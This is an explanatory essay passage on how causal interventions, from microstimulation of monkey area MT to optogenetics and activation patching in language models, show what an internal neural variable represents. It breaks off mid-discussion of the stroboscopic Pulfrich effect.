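# How causal interventions on neural activity show what an internal variable represents

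## What does it take for an internal variable to represent something?

Neuroscientists often claim that activity in part of the brain represents something, such as the direction an object is moving or the presence of a face. Researchers who study artificial neural networks make the same kind of claim about the numbers inside a language model. A causal intervention tests such a claim by changing the activity directly. If the activity represents the direction of motion, then changing it in the right way should change how an animal responds to motion or what a person reports seeing. Recording activity is usually easier than changing it, but recorded activity can correlate with something in the world without playing any part in how the system processes or responds to it.

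A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other cells. Its firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second. Many neurons in the visual parts of the brain fire faster for some stimuli than for others, and physiologists call such a neuron tuned to the stimulus property that changes its rate. The exact timing of the spikes can also vary with the stimulus. Rate and timing are both internal variables, meaning quantities inside a system that can vary.

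An artificial neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results, and does some further simple arithmetic before passing them on. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. A layer's activations form a vector, so an internal variable can be a single activation or a direction in the space of these vectors. At the end, the network produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the words or word fragments that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

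### A depth signal without perceived depth

A person's two eyes see the world from slightly different positions, so a nearby object falls at different places in the two images. This difference is called binocular disparity. Random-dot stereograms show that people can judge depth from disparity alone. Both eyes see the same field of random bright and dark dots, except that the experimenter shifts a patch of dots sideways in one eye's image. The viewer sees the patch in front of or behind the other dots. In an anti-correlated stereogram, the experimenter also reverses the contrast in one eye's image, so every dot that is bright for one eye is dark for the other.

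Neurons in area V1, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, respond to disparity in both kinds of display. With anti-correlated dots, their tuning weakens and inverts, so the disparity that normally produces the strongest response now produces the weakest. *First- and second-order contributions to depth perception in anti-correlated random dot stereograms* explains that these neurons' responses depend on the correlation between the two eyes' images, and reversing the contrast turns a high positive correlation into a negative one. An experimenter could still work out the disparity of the display from the recordings.

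Human viewers mostly cannot judge depth from contrast-reversed dots. In *Depth Perception Not Found in Human Observers*, Hibbard, Scott-Brown and colleagues (2014) showed 37 people a circular patch of dots inside a ring of ordinary dots and asked whether the patch looked nearer or farther than the ring. When the patch also had ordinary dots, all but one person did better than chance. When its dots were contrast-reversed, the group performed at chance and confidence ratings stayed low, whether the display lasted 80 or 400 milliseconds. One person scored above chance with the reversed dots, which is no more than luck would produce among 37 people.

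The result depends somewhat on the display. A few earlier experiments had found weak depth in the reversed direction for some observers. In 2022, *Robust natural depth for anticorrelated random dot stereogram for edge stimuli* reported reliable depth in the normal direction when the stimulus was a horizontal edge. For circular patches like Hibbard's, V1 still carries a disparity signal even though the viewer sees little or no depth.

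In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, Cicmil and Krug (2015) use this case to warn that some neurons may only "echo" information that later stages of processing do not use. Recordings from later stages fit perception better. Hibbard and colleagues note that neurons in the visual areas V4 and TEs show no disparity-selective response to anti-correlated dots.

The brain may still use the V1 signal. Anti-correlated displays make the eyes turn inward or outward, as they do when a person looks between near and far objects, but in the wrong direction for the disparity shown. In *The Physiology of Stereopsis*, Cumming and DeAngelis (2001) thought the V1 neurons might mainly control these vergence movements. They considered it more likely that V1 is an early stage of depth perception and that later areas discard its false matches. The recordings alone do not show which account is correct.

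### Vehicle, content and three conditions

Any claim about representation involves a vehicle, which is the physical state that does the representing, and a content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends the distinction to AI researchers because they use the word "feature" both for a property of the picture, such as a dog's snout, and for the part of the network that responds to it. In V1 the vehicle might be a firing rate. It is harder to say whether its content is a disparity, a depth or a distance for the eyes to converge on.

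Philosophers disagree about what ties a vehicle to its content. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, does not pick a theory. She collects three conditions that have wide support among philosophers and asks how an experimenter could test them in a language model:

- **Information:** the vehicle carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
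- **Misrepresentation:** the vehicle can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the same conditions to a puzzle that psychologists give to children and animals. The child sees two pairs of pictures and must say whether the pairs show the same relation (both match or both differ). Suppose the child compares the pictures within each pair, then compares the two results. The second pair is two faces, and the result of comparing them, B, is normally 1 if their expressions match and 0 if they differ. B therefore carries information about whether the expressions match. The child uses that information, because the last step takes B as an input. B can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling but something sets B to 0, the child will answer as though the expressions differed and get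 the puzzle wrong.

Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants explanations to cover failure as well as success. She imagines a language model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher who suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. The suggestion makes sense only if an activation can stand for "verb" when the word is a noun. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* points out that statistics alone do not supply this notion of error. If an internal state occurs when a dog is present and also, on dark evenings, when a fox is present, it carries some information about both, and nothing in the statistics makes its response to the fox an error.

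*Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions close to Information and Use but drops Misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so need not appear in a test for whether something is a representation. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which a general theory should avoid. But experimenters would find the reference to a task hard to drop. In anti-correlated displays, the disparity signal seems to affect eye movements without producing a judgement of depth, so whether the brain uses the signal depends on which task is meant.

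### Why decoding does not establish use

The usual way to test for Information is to train a decoder. This is a program that learns to predict a property of the stimulus from recorded activity, and researchers who work on language models call it a probe. Harding gives the reasoning in terms of mutual information. If Z is the property and h is the activation vector, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

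where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected error, if one measures it as cross-entropy, can never be smaller than H(Z | h). So a probe with a low error on new examples is good evidence that the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that error in information about the property.

Decoding a stimulus from neural activity shows only that the activity carries information about the stimulus. The experimenter supplies the decoder, and the brain or network may contain nothing that works like it. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, cite the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, to explain why information about a stimulus can only stay the same or shrink as signals pass from early stages of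 processing to later ones. The retina therefore carries at least as much information about whether a face is in view as any later area that gets its signals from the retina. A powerful enough decoder could detect the face from retinal activity, but hardly anyone would say that the retina represents faces.

One improvement is to record what the animal chooses as well as what it sees. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) count a feature of neural activity as part of the neural code only if it carries information about the stimulus and the animal uses that same information to choose. Suppose an animal must go left when it sees green and right when it sees blue. Spike timing carries stimulus information if an experimenter can use it to predict the colour, and choice information if the experimenter can use it to predict which way the animal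 will go.

A feature can carry information about both the stimulus and the choice and still contribute nothing to the task. In one of Panzeri's examples, two neurons both fire early after a green stimulus and late after a blue one, so the sum of their firing times reveals the colour. But the circuits that produce the choice don't have access to when the stimulus appeared. They can respond only to the difference between the two firing times, which is unrelated to the colour. An experimenter would find information about the stimulus and the choice in these neurons, although none of the colour information reaches the choice.

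Averages over many trials can hide this, so Panzeri and colleagues compare the neurons with the behaviour one trial at a time. Their measure, intersection information, is in its simplest form the probability that the decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal chooses correctly on the same trial. If the decoder is right on 80 per cent of trials and the animal on 75 per cent, both will be right on 60 per cent of trials even if the two are independent. A figure above 60 per cent means that the animal tends to succeed when the neurons carry accurate information. The analysis toolbox *MINT* computes a version of this measure, which its developers tried on recordings from the auditory cortex of mice that were telling tones apart.

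Panzeri and colleagues still insist on an intervention. Suppose one group of neurons drives the choice and a second group only receives a copy of its signal. The second group will show stimulus, choice and intersection information, all copied from the first. If experimenters can record from both groups, they can sometimes use statistics to distinguish them. But in practice nobody records every neuron that might matter, so an unrecorded group could always be driving the choice.

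### Interventions and readouts

An intervention sets an internal variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. In the case of the copied signal, the experimenter would impose activity on the second group of neurons regardless of what the first group was doing. If the animal's choices still varied with the second group's activity, that activity would have to be influencing them. The choices would stop varying with it if the second group held only a copy of the signal.

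In a computational model, this operation is exact. Geiger and colleagues describe a hard intervention as replacing the rule that computes a variable with a constant. Experimenters come close to this in artificial networks, for instance with activation patching, which overwrites activations with those from another input. They have less control in brains. Microstimulation passes a small current through an electrode to make nearby neurons fire, but experimenters rarely know precisely what activity the current has produced.

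The readout is the behaviour, report or output the experimenter measures to detect the effect. For the stereograms it was a key press for "nearer" or "farther", and for a language model it is often a change in the logits. The choice of readout can determine whether the experimenter finds an effect. For example, altering disparity signals in V1 might change eye movements without changing reports of depth.

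To establish Use, the experimenter has to change the information that the neurons carry and check whether the animal's choices follow the change. An effect on the readout alone is not enough. Panzeri and colleagues distinguish neurons that supply information about the stimulus from those that affect performance in some other way, for example by changing how attentive the animal is. Silencing either kind could make the animal worse at telling green from blue.

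Harding builds this requirement into her test of Use for language models. The experimenter reduces the information that an activation vector carries about the property, leaves the vector otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse at its task. Reducing the information is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract it. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that makes every successful probe less certain, provided that the probe is a plausible stand-in for those layers. Leaving the rest of the vector unchanged is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties. For example, a model that correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" for the gap in "The man with the children … at us" may rely both on which nouns are singular and on the grammatical structure that makes "man" the subject. An edit meant to erase information about singular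 and plural could also damage the information about structure, and the model would then do worse even if it didn't use the information about singular and plural.

### Changing the picture instead of the brain

Some experiments are causal and still leave Use untested. In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) hold that randomisation makes an inference causal, because the experimenter sets one variable independently of all the others. They describe a marmoset that hears sounds from random positions while an experimenter records from its auditory neurons. Because the positions are random, the experiment can show that the sound's position causes changes in the neurons and in the animal's behaviour. But it shows only a correlation between the neurons' activity and the behaviour, because the experimenter did not set that activity.

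The same distinction applies to a recent large test of claims about the human visual system. Neuroscientists find areas for faces, places or words by showing people pictures in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue (voxels), and looking for the voxels that respond most. But a region that responds strongly to pictures of surfing might be responding to water or to a certain body posture. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) introduces BrainTRACE, an automated check for such mistakes. For each of 260 concepts, AI models generate pictures that show the concept, pictures of related things, and edited copies of the original pictures that remove the concept and change as little else as possible. For the concept "text", a sign with writing on it becomes the same sign with painted shapes. A region passes if it responds more strongly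 to the concept than to the edited copies and the related pictures.

In one volunteer's data, regions chosen for their strong response to a concept were false positives 73.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead chose regions by how specific their responses were, the rate fell to 23 per cent, partly because this method selected no region for some concepts.

The researchers edited pictures and did not alter anyone's brain activity. Nobody in a scanner saw the edited pictures, and a computer model predicted the fMRI responses to them. As a partial check, the researchers used an existing dataset of real scans from people looking at thousands of photographs. For each method's 50 best concepts, they scored how far the response to the concept exceeded the response to related pictures. For regions chosen by MindSimulator, an earlier method that ranks voxels by the strength of their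 response, the average score was −0.44 on predicted responses to generated pictures but 0.27 on real scans. BrainTRACE's regions scored 0.62 and 0.71. The test is also strict, because it compares each voxel's response to the concept with its response to whichever rival pictures excite it most. The figure of 73.4 per cent therefore depends on the prediction model and on a strict standard, though the advantage of checking for specificity also appears in the real scans.

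Even a perfect score would not show whether the brain uses a region's response to recognise the concept. To find out, someone would have to change the response itself and observe what the person sees or does.

### Four kinds of evidence

BrainTRACE does bear on whether a region responds to the concept itself or to something that usually accompanies it, a question that Harding's conditions do not single out. Pohl and colleagues treat this question separately. Their framework, published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in 2026, sorts the evidence for a neural representation into four categories: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Their example is a person who looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. Let s be the ripeness of the apple, r the neural response, and n any other property, such as colour.

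The response is sensitive to ripeness if one can infer ripeness from it. The measure is I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes. It is specific if most of its own variation comes with changes in ripeness, which gives I(s; r) / H(r). It is invariant to colour if, among equally ripe apples, colour makes no further difference to it:

1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).

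All three range from 0 to 1. Functionality means that later processes use the response, for example in the decision to eat the apple. Pohl and colleagues hold that functionality must be judged causally, and they regard direct interventions on the response as especially strong evidence.

Sensitivity corresponds closely to Harding's Information, and functionality to Use. Specificity and invariance are additional criteria that help determine what the content is. If all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including a variety that stays green when ripe separates the two. BrainTRACE does much the same when it removes a concept from a picture and keeps the background. This tests whether the response still depends on the concept when other properties stay fixed, which Pohl calls conditional sensitivity.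 The V1 neurons fail a test of this kind. They are sensitive to disparity but not invariant to contrast, because the same disparity produces a different response when the experimenter reverses the dots' contrast.

The four do not include misrepresentation. Pohl and colleagues allow for errors, as when someone who knows little about trees mistakes another species for a beech, but in their framework frequent errors only lower the sensitivity of the response. Harding's condition requires a standard by which a particular response on a particular occasion is wrong, which a low sensitivity score does not provide.

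### Marr's three levels

Both lists concern states inside a system, and in 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which to describe what such states do. The computational level covers the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps.

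Adding up a restaurant bill shows how the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels differ. At the computational level, the problem is to find the sum of the prices. One diner adds the figures column by column from the right, carrying digits to the next column. Another rounds every price up to a whole pound and subtracts the excess at the end. They solve the same problem with different algorithms. At the implementation level, the diner who adds by columns may carry out the same steps with a pencil on a napkin or in their head.

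Claims about representation belong mainly to the algorithmic level. The diner who adds column by column must have something, on paper or in the brain, that stands for the carried digit, while the diner who rounds need not. Harding notes that a neural network might have no correct description at this level. We could still describe its outputs for given inputs and how it transforms its vectors, but it would be misleading to talk about nouns, verbs or carried digits inside it. She finds it more convincing that current language models do represent linguistic properties, and adds that arguing for either view requires first saying what a representation is.

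## What does altering a neural signal show about its content?

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed a weak current into the brains of monkeys that were judging which way a field of dots was moving. The current shifted the monkeys' answers, nearly always towards the direction the stimulated neurons were tuned to. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes this experiment and two others on the same part of the brain. Together, the three experiments show why a change in the content of an animal's answer is better evidence about representation than a drop in its performance.

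### Adding motion to the dots

The middle temporal area (MT, or V5) is a part of the visual cortex beyond V1. More than 90 per cent of its neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Each fires fastest for one direction, called its preferred direction, and the opposite direction is called its null direction. Each also responds only to motion in one part of the visual field, its receptive field. Neighbouring neurons are grouped into columns. The neurons within a column share a preferred direction, which changes in an orderly way from one column to the next. A current that reaches about one column therefore excites mostly neurons with the same preferred direction.

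The monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while a patch of dots appeared to one side, inside the neurons' receptive field. Some of the dots moved together, in either the preferred or the null direction, and the others appeared at random places. The experimenters varied the percentage that moved together around the lowest level at which the monkey could do the task. When the dots disappeared, two small lights came on, and the monkey looked at one of them to report the direction. It got a drink if it was right.

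On half the trials, chosen at random, the experimenters also sent 200 pulses a second of 10 microamps each through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible. Earlier measurements suggested that such a current directly excites neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode tip. The experimenters used only sites where the preferred direction had stayed the same over at least 150 micrometres of the electrode's path.

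Researchers stimulated 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkey's choices at 30 sites, and at 29 of those the monkey chose the neurons' preferred direction more often. If each of the 30 changes had been equally likely to go either way, 29 or more would have gone toward the preferred direction about three times in 100 million.

The experimenters also measured the effect in units of the stimulus. Without the current, the proportion of preferred choices rises along an S-shaped curve as the motion goes from strong null to strong preferred. The current moves the whole curve sideways. A simple logistic model shows how to convert the change in choices into an amount of motion:

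ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b·c + d·s

Here P is the probability of a preferred choice and c is the percentage of dots moving together, which is negative when they move in the null direction. The term s is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off. Switching on the current has the same effect on P as adding d/b to c. At one site the current had the same effect as an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots moving in the preferred direction, and at another the same effect as an extra 20.1 per cent.

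The current also affects the speed of choices. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. Stimulating MT made choices of the preferred direction faster and choices of the opposite direction slower, as adding real motion would.

Even if stimulation has the same effect as a certain amount of motion, that does not by itself show that the neurons represent motion. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) also biased choices about moving dots by stimulating the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), at sites where neurons stay active while a monkey remembers where to look. The current in MT could likewise have pushed the monkey towards a particular eye movement. Newsome and colleagues think this very unlikely, partly because the positions of the two lights varied widely between sites and were not consistently related to any one direction of motion.

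### Why a shift is better evidence than an impairment

In another of the three experiments, Newsome's group injected a toxin that destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction. It judged motion as well as before on the unaffected side of its visual field, and it could still judge the orientation of stationary stripes on the affected side.

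Even so, Newsome and colleagues say that the injury does not show what MT contributes. MT might only send a steady, non-specific input to another area that carries the direction signals. Losing that input would make the monkey worse at the task even if MT's own direction signals played no part in it. Damage to the optic nerve would also make a monkey worse at judging motion, but that would not show that the optic nerve contains neurons tuned to direction.

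The stimulation result is much harder to explain in this way. There is no reason for a non-specific input to favour upward motion at one site and downward motion at another. In the logistic model, an intervention that only made the monkey less attentive or its signals noisier would reduce b, flattening the S-shaped curve. It would not produce a d whose sign matched the preferred direction the experimenters had recorded beforehand. The hypothesis that the neurons represent direction predicts the sign of d at each site, whereas many hypotheses predict that damage will worsen performance.

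Cicmil and Krug describe epilepsy patients with electrodes over parts of the temporal lobe that responded selectively to faces. At two-thirds of these sites, a current either caused a face-related hallucination or briefly stopped the patient naming familiar faces. The hallucinations are more informative about what the site represents, because a failure to name a face could come from a problem with seeing it, remembering the person or finding the word. In another study, though, current applied over a face area produced nothing or only a simple spot of light.

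Impairments show whether the animal needs the signal, a question that shifts leave open. After a small injury to MT, a monkey that practised daily recovered within a week. Destroying all of MT on one side caused a permanent but milder deficit, so other pathways must be able to take over some of MT's function. A shift shows that the animal uses MT's signal when it is present, but Newsome and colleagues add that most motion perception might still depend on other areas.

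### Controls for the effects of the current

Current might alter a monkey's choices for reasons unrelated to the neurons' tuning. For example, it could distract the monkey or spread far beyond the stimulated column. The best control is to move the electrode slightly, to neurons with different tuning. In one case, the preferred direction reversed abruptly as the electrode advanced. Stimulating on either side of the reversal, at points only 250 micrometres apart, biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions, which distraction would not do.

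In another control, the experimenters left the electrode in place and moved the dots outside the neurons' receptive field. The effect became much weaker or disappeared. If the current had simply made the monkey prefer one answer, it should have worked wherever the dots were.

Varying the strength of the current also tests whether the effect depends on tuning. A stronger current reaches more columns, including some tuned to other directions. If the effect depends on tuning, beyond some strength the shift should become less specific and the monkey should judge motion less accurately. If the current instead works by distracting or startling the monkey, a stronger current should increase the same effect.

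The rewards matter too, because animals can learn to treat almost any sensation as a cue. Salzman's monkeys got a drink for reporting the dots' real direction. If they followed the current when the dots moved in the null direction, they got no drink, so the training gave them no reason to follow it.

### Depth and rotation

Many MT neurons are also tuned to binocular disparity. In 1998 DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome repeated the experiment with monkeys that judged whether dots were near or far. The current shifted choices at 43 of 65 sites, and at 42 of these the shift was towards the neurons' preferred disparity. The other site had weak disparity tuning. The slope of the curve, b in the logistic model, changed significantly at only four sites, so the current acted like extra depth information and rarely like noise.

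The V1 recordings with anti-correlated dots could not show whether the disparity signal contributed to perceived depth or only to vergence eye movements. In MT, reported depth changed with the signal, but the experimenters saw no systematic change in vergence.

Krug, Cicmil and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Role for V5/MT Neurons Coding Motion-Disparity Conjunctions*, tested a more specific claim about content. Their monkeys watched dots that appeared to lie on a transparent rotating cylinder, with the dots on the front and back surfaces moving in opposite directions. If the rightward-moving dots are in front, the cylinder turns counterclockwise seen from above, and if they are at the back, it turns clockwise. Without disparity, a viewer can't tell which surface is in front, so the direction of rotation is ambiguous.

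The display always contains both directions of motion and both depths. Strengthening the signal for rightward motion at every depth, or the signal for nearness, would therefore not favour either rotation. Only strengthening a signal that combines direction and depth, such as "rightward and near", should change the answer.

At a site tuned to rightward motion and near disparities, the current made the monkey report counterclockwise rotation more often, as if the experimenters had added 0.015 degrees of disparity. At another site in the same monkey, tuned to rightward motion and far disparities, the current produced more clockwise reports, but the shift was equivalent to only 0.002 degrees. Across all 48 sites, the median shift was 0.38 of the monkey's threshold for telling the rotations apart. Only nine of the sites preferred far disparities, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than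 for the overall effect.

One might also expect better-tuned sites to produce larger shifts. *The neural events that change perception* (Krug and Parker, 2017) reports this pattern for the cylinder, but in the original data it was statistically significant in one monkey and absent in the other. The pattern was clearer in the 1998 depth experiment, where the effect was generally small at weakly tuned sites.

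A task that does not require depth gives a different result. *Microstimulation of Neurons Distinguishes Neural Contribution to Perception* (2004) summarises an experiment in which DeAngelis and Newsome asked three monkeys to report only the direction of dots. Stimulating sites tuned to direction alone biased all three monkeys' reports. Stimulating sites tuned to both direction and disparity had no effect in two of the monkeys, even though neurons at those sites carried useful information about direction. It did bias the third monkey, which was also the best at the task. DeAngelis and Newsome suggest that the monkeys had learned different strategies.

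How the brain uses a group of neurons can therefore vary between individuals as well as between tasks. Krug's monkeys had to combine motion with depth, and stimulating neurons tuned to both strongly affected their judgments. An experimenter who stimulated such neurons only in a direction task might have concluded that the brain does not use them.

### Replacing a vibration with current

In all these experiments, the current altered an animal's response to something it was seeing. In 1998, Romo and colleagues used current in place of the stimulus. They studied flutter, the sensation of a vibration on the skin at roughly 5 to 50 cycles a second. Some neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex, the first cortical area for touch, fire in time with such a vibration.

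Monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, one after the other, and reported whether the second was faster or slower. The experimenters then replaced the second vibration with pulses of current into the part of the cortex that responds to that finger. The frequencies of the vibration and the pulses both changed from trial to trial. The monkeys judged the pulses reliably, and their answers were statistically indistinguishable from those they gave to real vibrations.

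This makes it harder to argue that the current was just an arbitrary cue. To answer correctly, the monkey had to compare the pulses with its memory of a real vibration, so the two had to be comparable on a single frequency scale. If the pulses had felt like something unrelated, the monkey would have had to learn separately how each pulse rate ranked against each vibration. The experiment also tests many values of the variable, whereas the MT experiments mostly shifted it by a fixed amount in one direction.

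The experiment also provides some evidence about the vehicle. Irregularly spaced pulses worked almost as well as regular ones if their average frequency was the same. The monkeys evidently did not need the regular rhythm to judge frequency, even though the neurons normally follow it.

### A heading the fly does not have

Experimenters can compare some neural signals with a stimulus, such as a dot display or a vibration, but some internal variables have no such stimulus. In a fruit fly's brain, a ring of cells called EPG neurons tracks which way the fly is facing. One part of the ring is more active than the rest, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. A fly can use a landmark to keep the bump aligned, but *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* explains that the angle between the landmark and the bump differs from fly to fly.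 The bump can therefore be in the same position when a light is straight ahead of one fly and to the left of another.

Jonathan Green and colleagues in Gaby Maimon's laboratory tested whether flies steer by this signal. According to Rockefeller University's *Fruit flies find their way by setting navigational goals*, they tethered flies on top of a ball that turned as the flies walked, inside a screen showing one bright vertical bar. A fly would often keep the bar at the same angle, such as 45 degrees to its right, for tens of minutes. When the experimenters made the bar jump sideways, the fly slowed and turned until the bar was back at that angle.

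They then moved the bump itself by stimulating the brain. The flies again slowed down and turned by an amount that matched how far the bump had moved, correcting a change of heading that had not happened.

Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, repeated the experiment in another laboratory. They altered the genes of some flies so that a puff of the chemical ATP would excite a second group of neurons, which normally signal the fly's turning speed to the EPG ring. The puff made the bump jump as if the fly had turned. In flies without the gene needed for this excitation, the bump rarely jumped after a puff.

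The bump jumped clockwise on some trials and counterclockwise on others, and the flies turned, on average, in whichever direction brought it back by the shorter route. A fly merely startled by the puff would not have turned the correct way for each jump. However, the effect was less reliable than a reflex. The bump returned to its starting place on only 40 per cent of trials, and the turns came after more variable delays than in Green's experiment. The experimenters also had to infer that the fly had a goal from its steady walking in one direction.

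*Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* gives a reason to think the bump represents heading and is not a command to turn. According to the paper, the fly's brain compares its heading with a goal angle, and the difference determines which way the fly turns. If that is right, the same bump position should lead to a left turn when the goal is on one side and a right turn when it is on the other, whereas a command to turn left would not depend on the goal in this way.

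Silencing neurons again gives weaker evidence about what they represent. When experimenters silence the EPG neurons, flies can no longer keep an arbitrary angle to an artificial sun and head towards it instead. This shows that flies need these neurons to hold a course, but the same thing would happen if the neurons stored the goal. When experimenters move the bump of activity and the fly makes a matching correction, the result supports the more specific claim that the bump's position represents the current heading.

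The fly experiment also meets Harding's third condition, misrepresentation, unusually clearly. Before the jump, the fly was on course. Afterwards, the bump stood for a heading the fly did not have, and in correcting it the fly turned off course. The signal was wrong in a definite sense, because we can compare it with the direction the fly was actually facing.

### Writing patterns into chosen neurons

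Microstimulation works in MT because neurons with similar tuning lie close together. In the mouse visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same orientation are scattered among others, so a current would excite all kinds at once. Optogenetics lets experimenters choose among them by giving neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switching them on or off with light. Lucas (2026), in *2026 Nobel Prize in Medicine Honors Breakthrough*, describes the work for which Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won that year's prize. In the most precise version, a hologram splits a laser beam into many small spots, each aimed at a single neuron. Experimenters can first record how every neuron responds to pictures and then stimulate only those with a particular preference.

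*Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* applied this method to mice discriminating between horizontal and vertical stripes. Stimulating neurons tuned to one orientation led the mice to give the response for that orientation. The activity that then spread through the cortex resembled the activity that real stripes produce.

The mice in the orientation experiment had been learning to tell the stimulated patterns apart, so they may have learned them as arbitrary cues. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used light to produce artificial patterns across large areas of the cortex, and mice learned to tell them apart for a reward. Such learning shows that a mouse can detect a pattern, but not that the pattern represented anything before training. The stimulated patterns' resemblance to natural activity is therefore an important part of the evidence from the orientation experiment.

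A newer microscope lets researchers write a pattern of activity in one brain area and follow its effects in others. The Transmitter's *Holographic mesoscope reads, writes from different cortical regions simultaneously* (2026) reports on the instrument, and *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* describes a test of it. The researchers trained a decoder on mice's neural responses to stripes at four orientations. They then stimulated groups of V1 neurons that shared a preferred orientation, without showing the mice anything, and found that the same decoder could classify the resulting activity. This shows that the written patterns carried orientation information in much the same form as natural ones, but it doesn't show that the mice used that information, because the test measured neural activity and not behaviour.

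Even single-neuron methods do not give complete control, because light aimed at one neuron can excite its neighbours. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* reduces this problem by measuring how strongly each neuron responds to light at nearby points, then choosing the points that best excite the targets while limiting the effect on other neurons.

The stimulated neurons also affect others through their normal connections. *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation* describes an experiment on LM, a higher visual area in mice. Stimulating LM neurons suppressed V1 neurons that responded to the same part of the visual field, but excited V1 neurons that responded to a slightly different part. So even an experimenter who controls one group of neurons exactly changes many others, any of which might contribute to the behaviour. *A real-time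 all-optical interface for dynamic perturbation of neural activity during behavior* reports that the effect of stimulation can also fade over repeated trials, and can even reverse with the animal's behavioural state. Its interface addresses this by monitoring the neurons continuously and timing each burst of light according to their current activity.

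## What does delaying a signal show when the percept is not about time?

When a dark filter covers one eye, a pendulum swinging from side to side in a flat plane appears to follow an ellipse, passing nearer to the viewer in one direction and farther away in the other. This is the Pulfrich effect, which Carl Pulfrich described in 1922. The retina takes longer to process a dim image than a bright one, so the signal from the covered eye reaches the brain late, and the viewer reports a change in depth.

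Microstimulation in MT added activity that the dots had not caused. Delaying a signal shifts existing activity in time but leaves it otherwise roughly unchanged, so it can test whether the signal's timing is part of the vehicle. This is harder to infer when people judge how long something lasted, because time is then also part of the content. Experiments on depth and smell avoid this problem because those percepts are not about time.

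### How a delay becomes a disparity

The explanation of the pendulum illusion is geometrical. Suppose the filter covers the right eye and delays its signal by a time Δt, while the pendulum moves rightward at speed v. When the right eye's signal places the pendulum at position x, the left eye's signal already places it at x + vΔt. The disparity is the difference between the two positions:

(x + vΔt) − x = vΔt

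Disparity therefore equals speed multiplied by delay. If the pendulum moves at 10 degrees per second and the delay is 16 milliseconds, the disparity is 10 × 0.016 = 0.16 degrees. For a pendulum a metre away and eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, this disparity makes the pendulum look about 4 centimetres nearer. At one of Krug's MT sites, the current had the same effect as a disparity about a tenth as large.

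On the return swing the disparity has the opposite sign, so the pendulum looks farther away than it is. At each end of the swing the pendulum stops for an instant, and the disparity is zero. The path therefore looks like an ellipse. A stationary object has no such disparity either, so it appears at its true distance however long the delay. The delay affects perceived depth only because the object moves in the meantime, so the late signal does not itself represent depth.

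Read and Cumming (2005), in *The stroboscopic Pulfrich effect is not evidence for the joint encoding*, conclude that the classic illusion reveals little about how neurons compute depth. The illusion confirms that people see depth when there is a disparity, but any mechanism that turns disparity into depth would produce it.

### Flashes that reach the eyes at different times

A stroboscopic version of the illusion seemed more informative. The target appears only in brief flashes, each a little farther along its path. Both eyes see each flash in the same place, but one eye sees it later. People still see depth, even though the two eyes never see the target at the same moment and so there is no disparity at any instant.

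Many researchers took this as evidence for neurons that encode motion and depth jointly. Such a neuron responds best to a particular direction of motion and a particular disparity, and a delay between the eyes changes its preferred disparity. Delaying the right eye's image makes neurons that prefer rightward motion respond best to farther disparities than usual. A neuron that normally prefers near, rightward-moving targets may then respond best to a rightward-moving target with no disparity. If later stages of processing don't account for the delay, they will treat this neuron's activity as a sign that the target is near.

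In 1997 Ning Qian and Richard Andersen built a mathematical model of this explanation. It predicts that people will see the full depth given by speed times delay, as if the target had moved continuously, when the flashes follow one another quickly enough. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results. In 1979 David Burr and John Ross found the full depth. Michael Morgan, in the same year, found it only when the flashes were 10 milliseconds apart, and less depth when they were 50 milliseconds apart.

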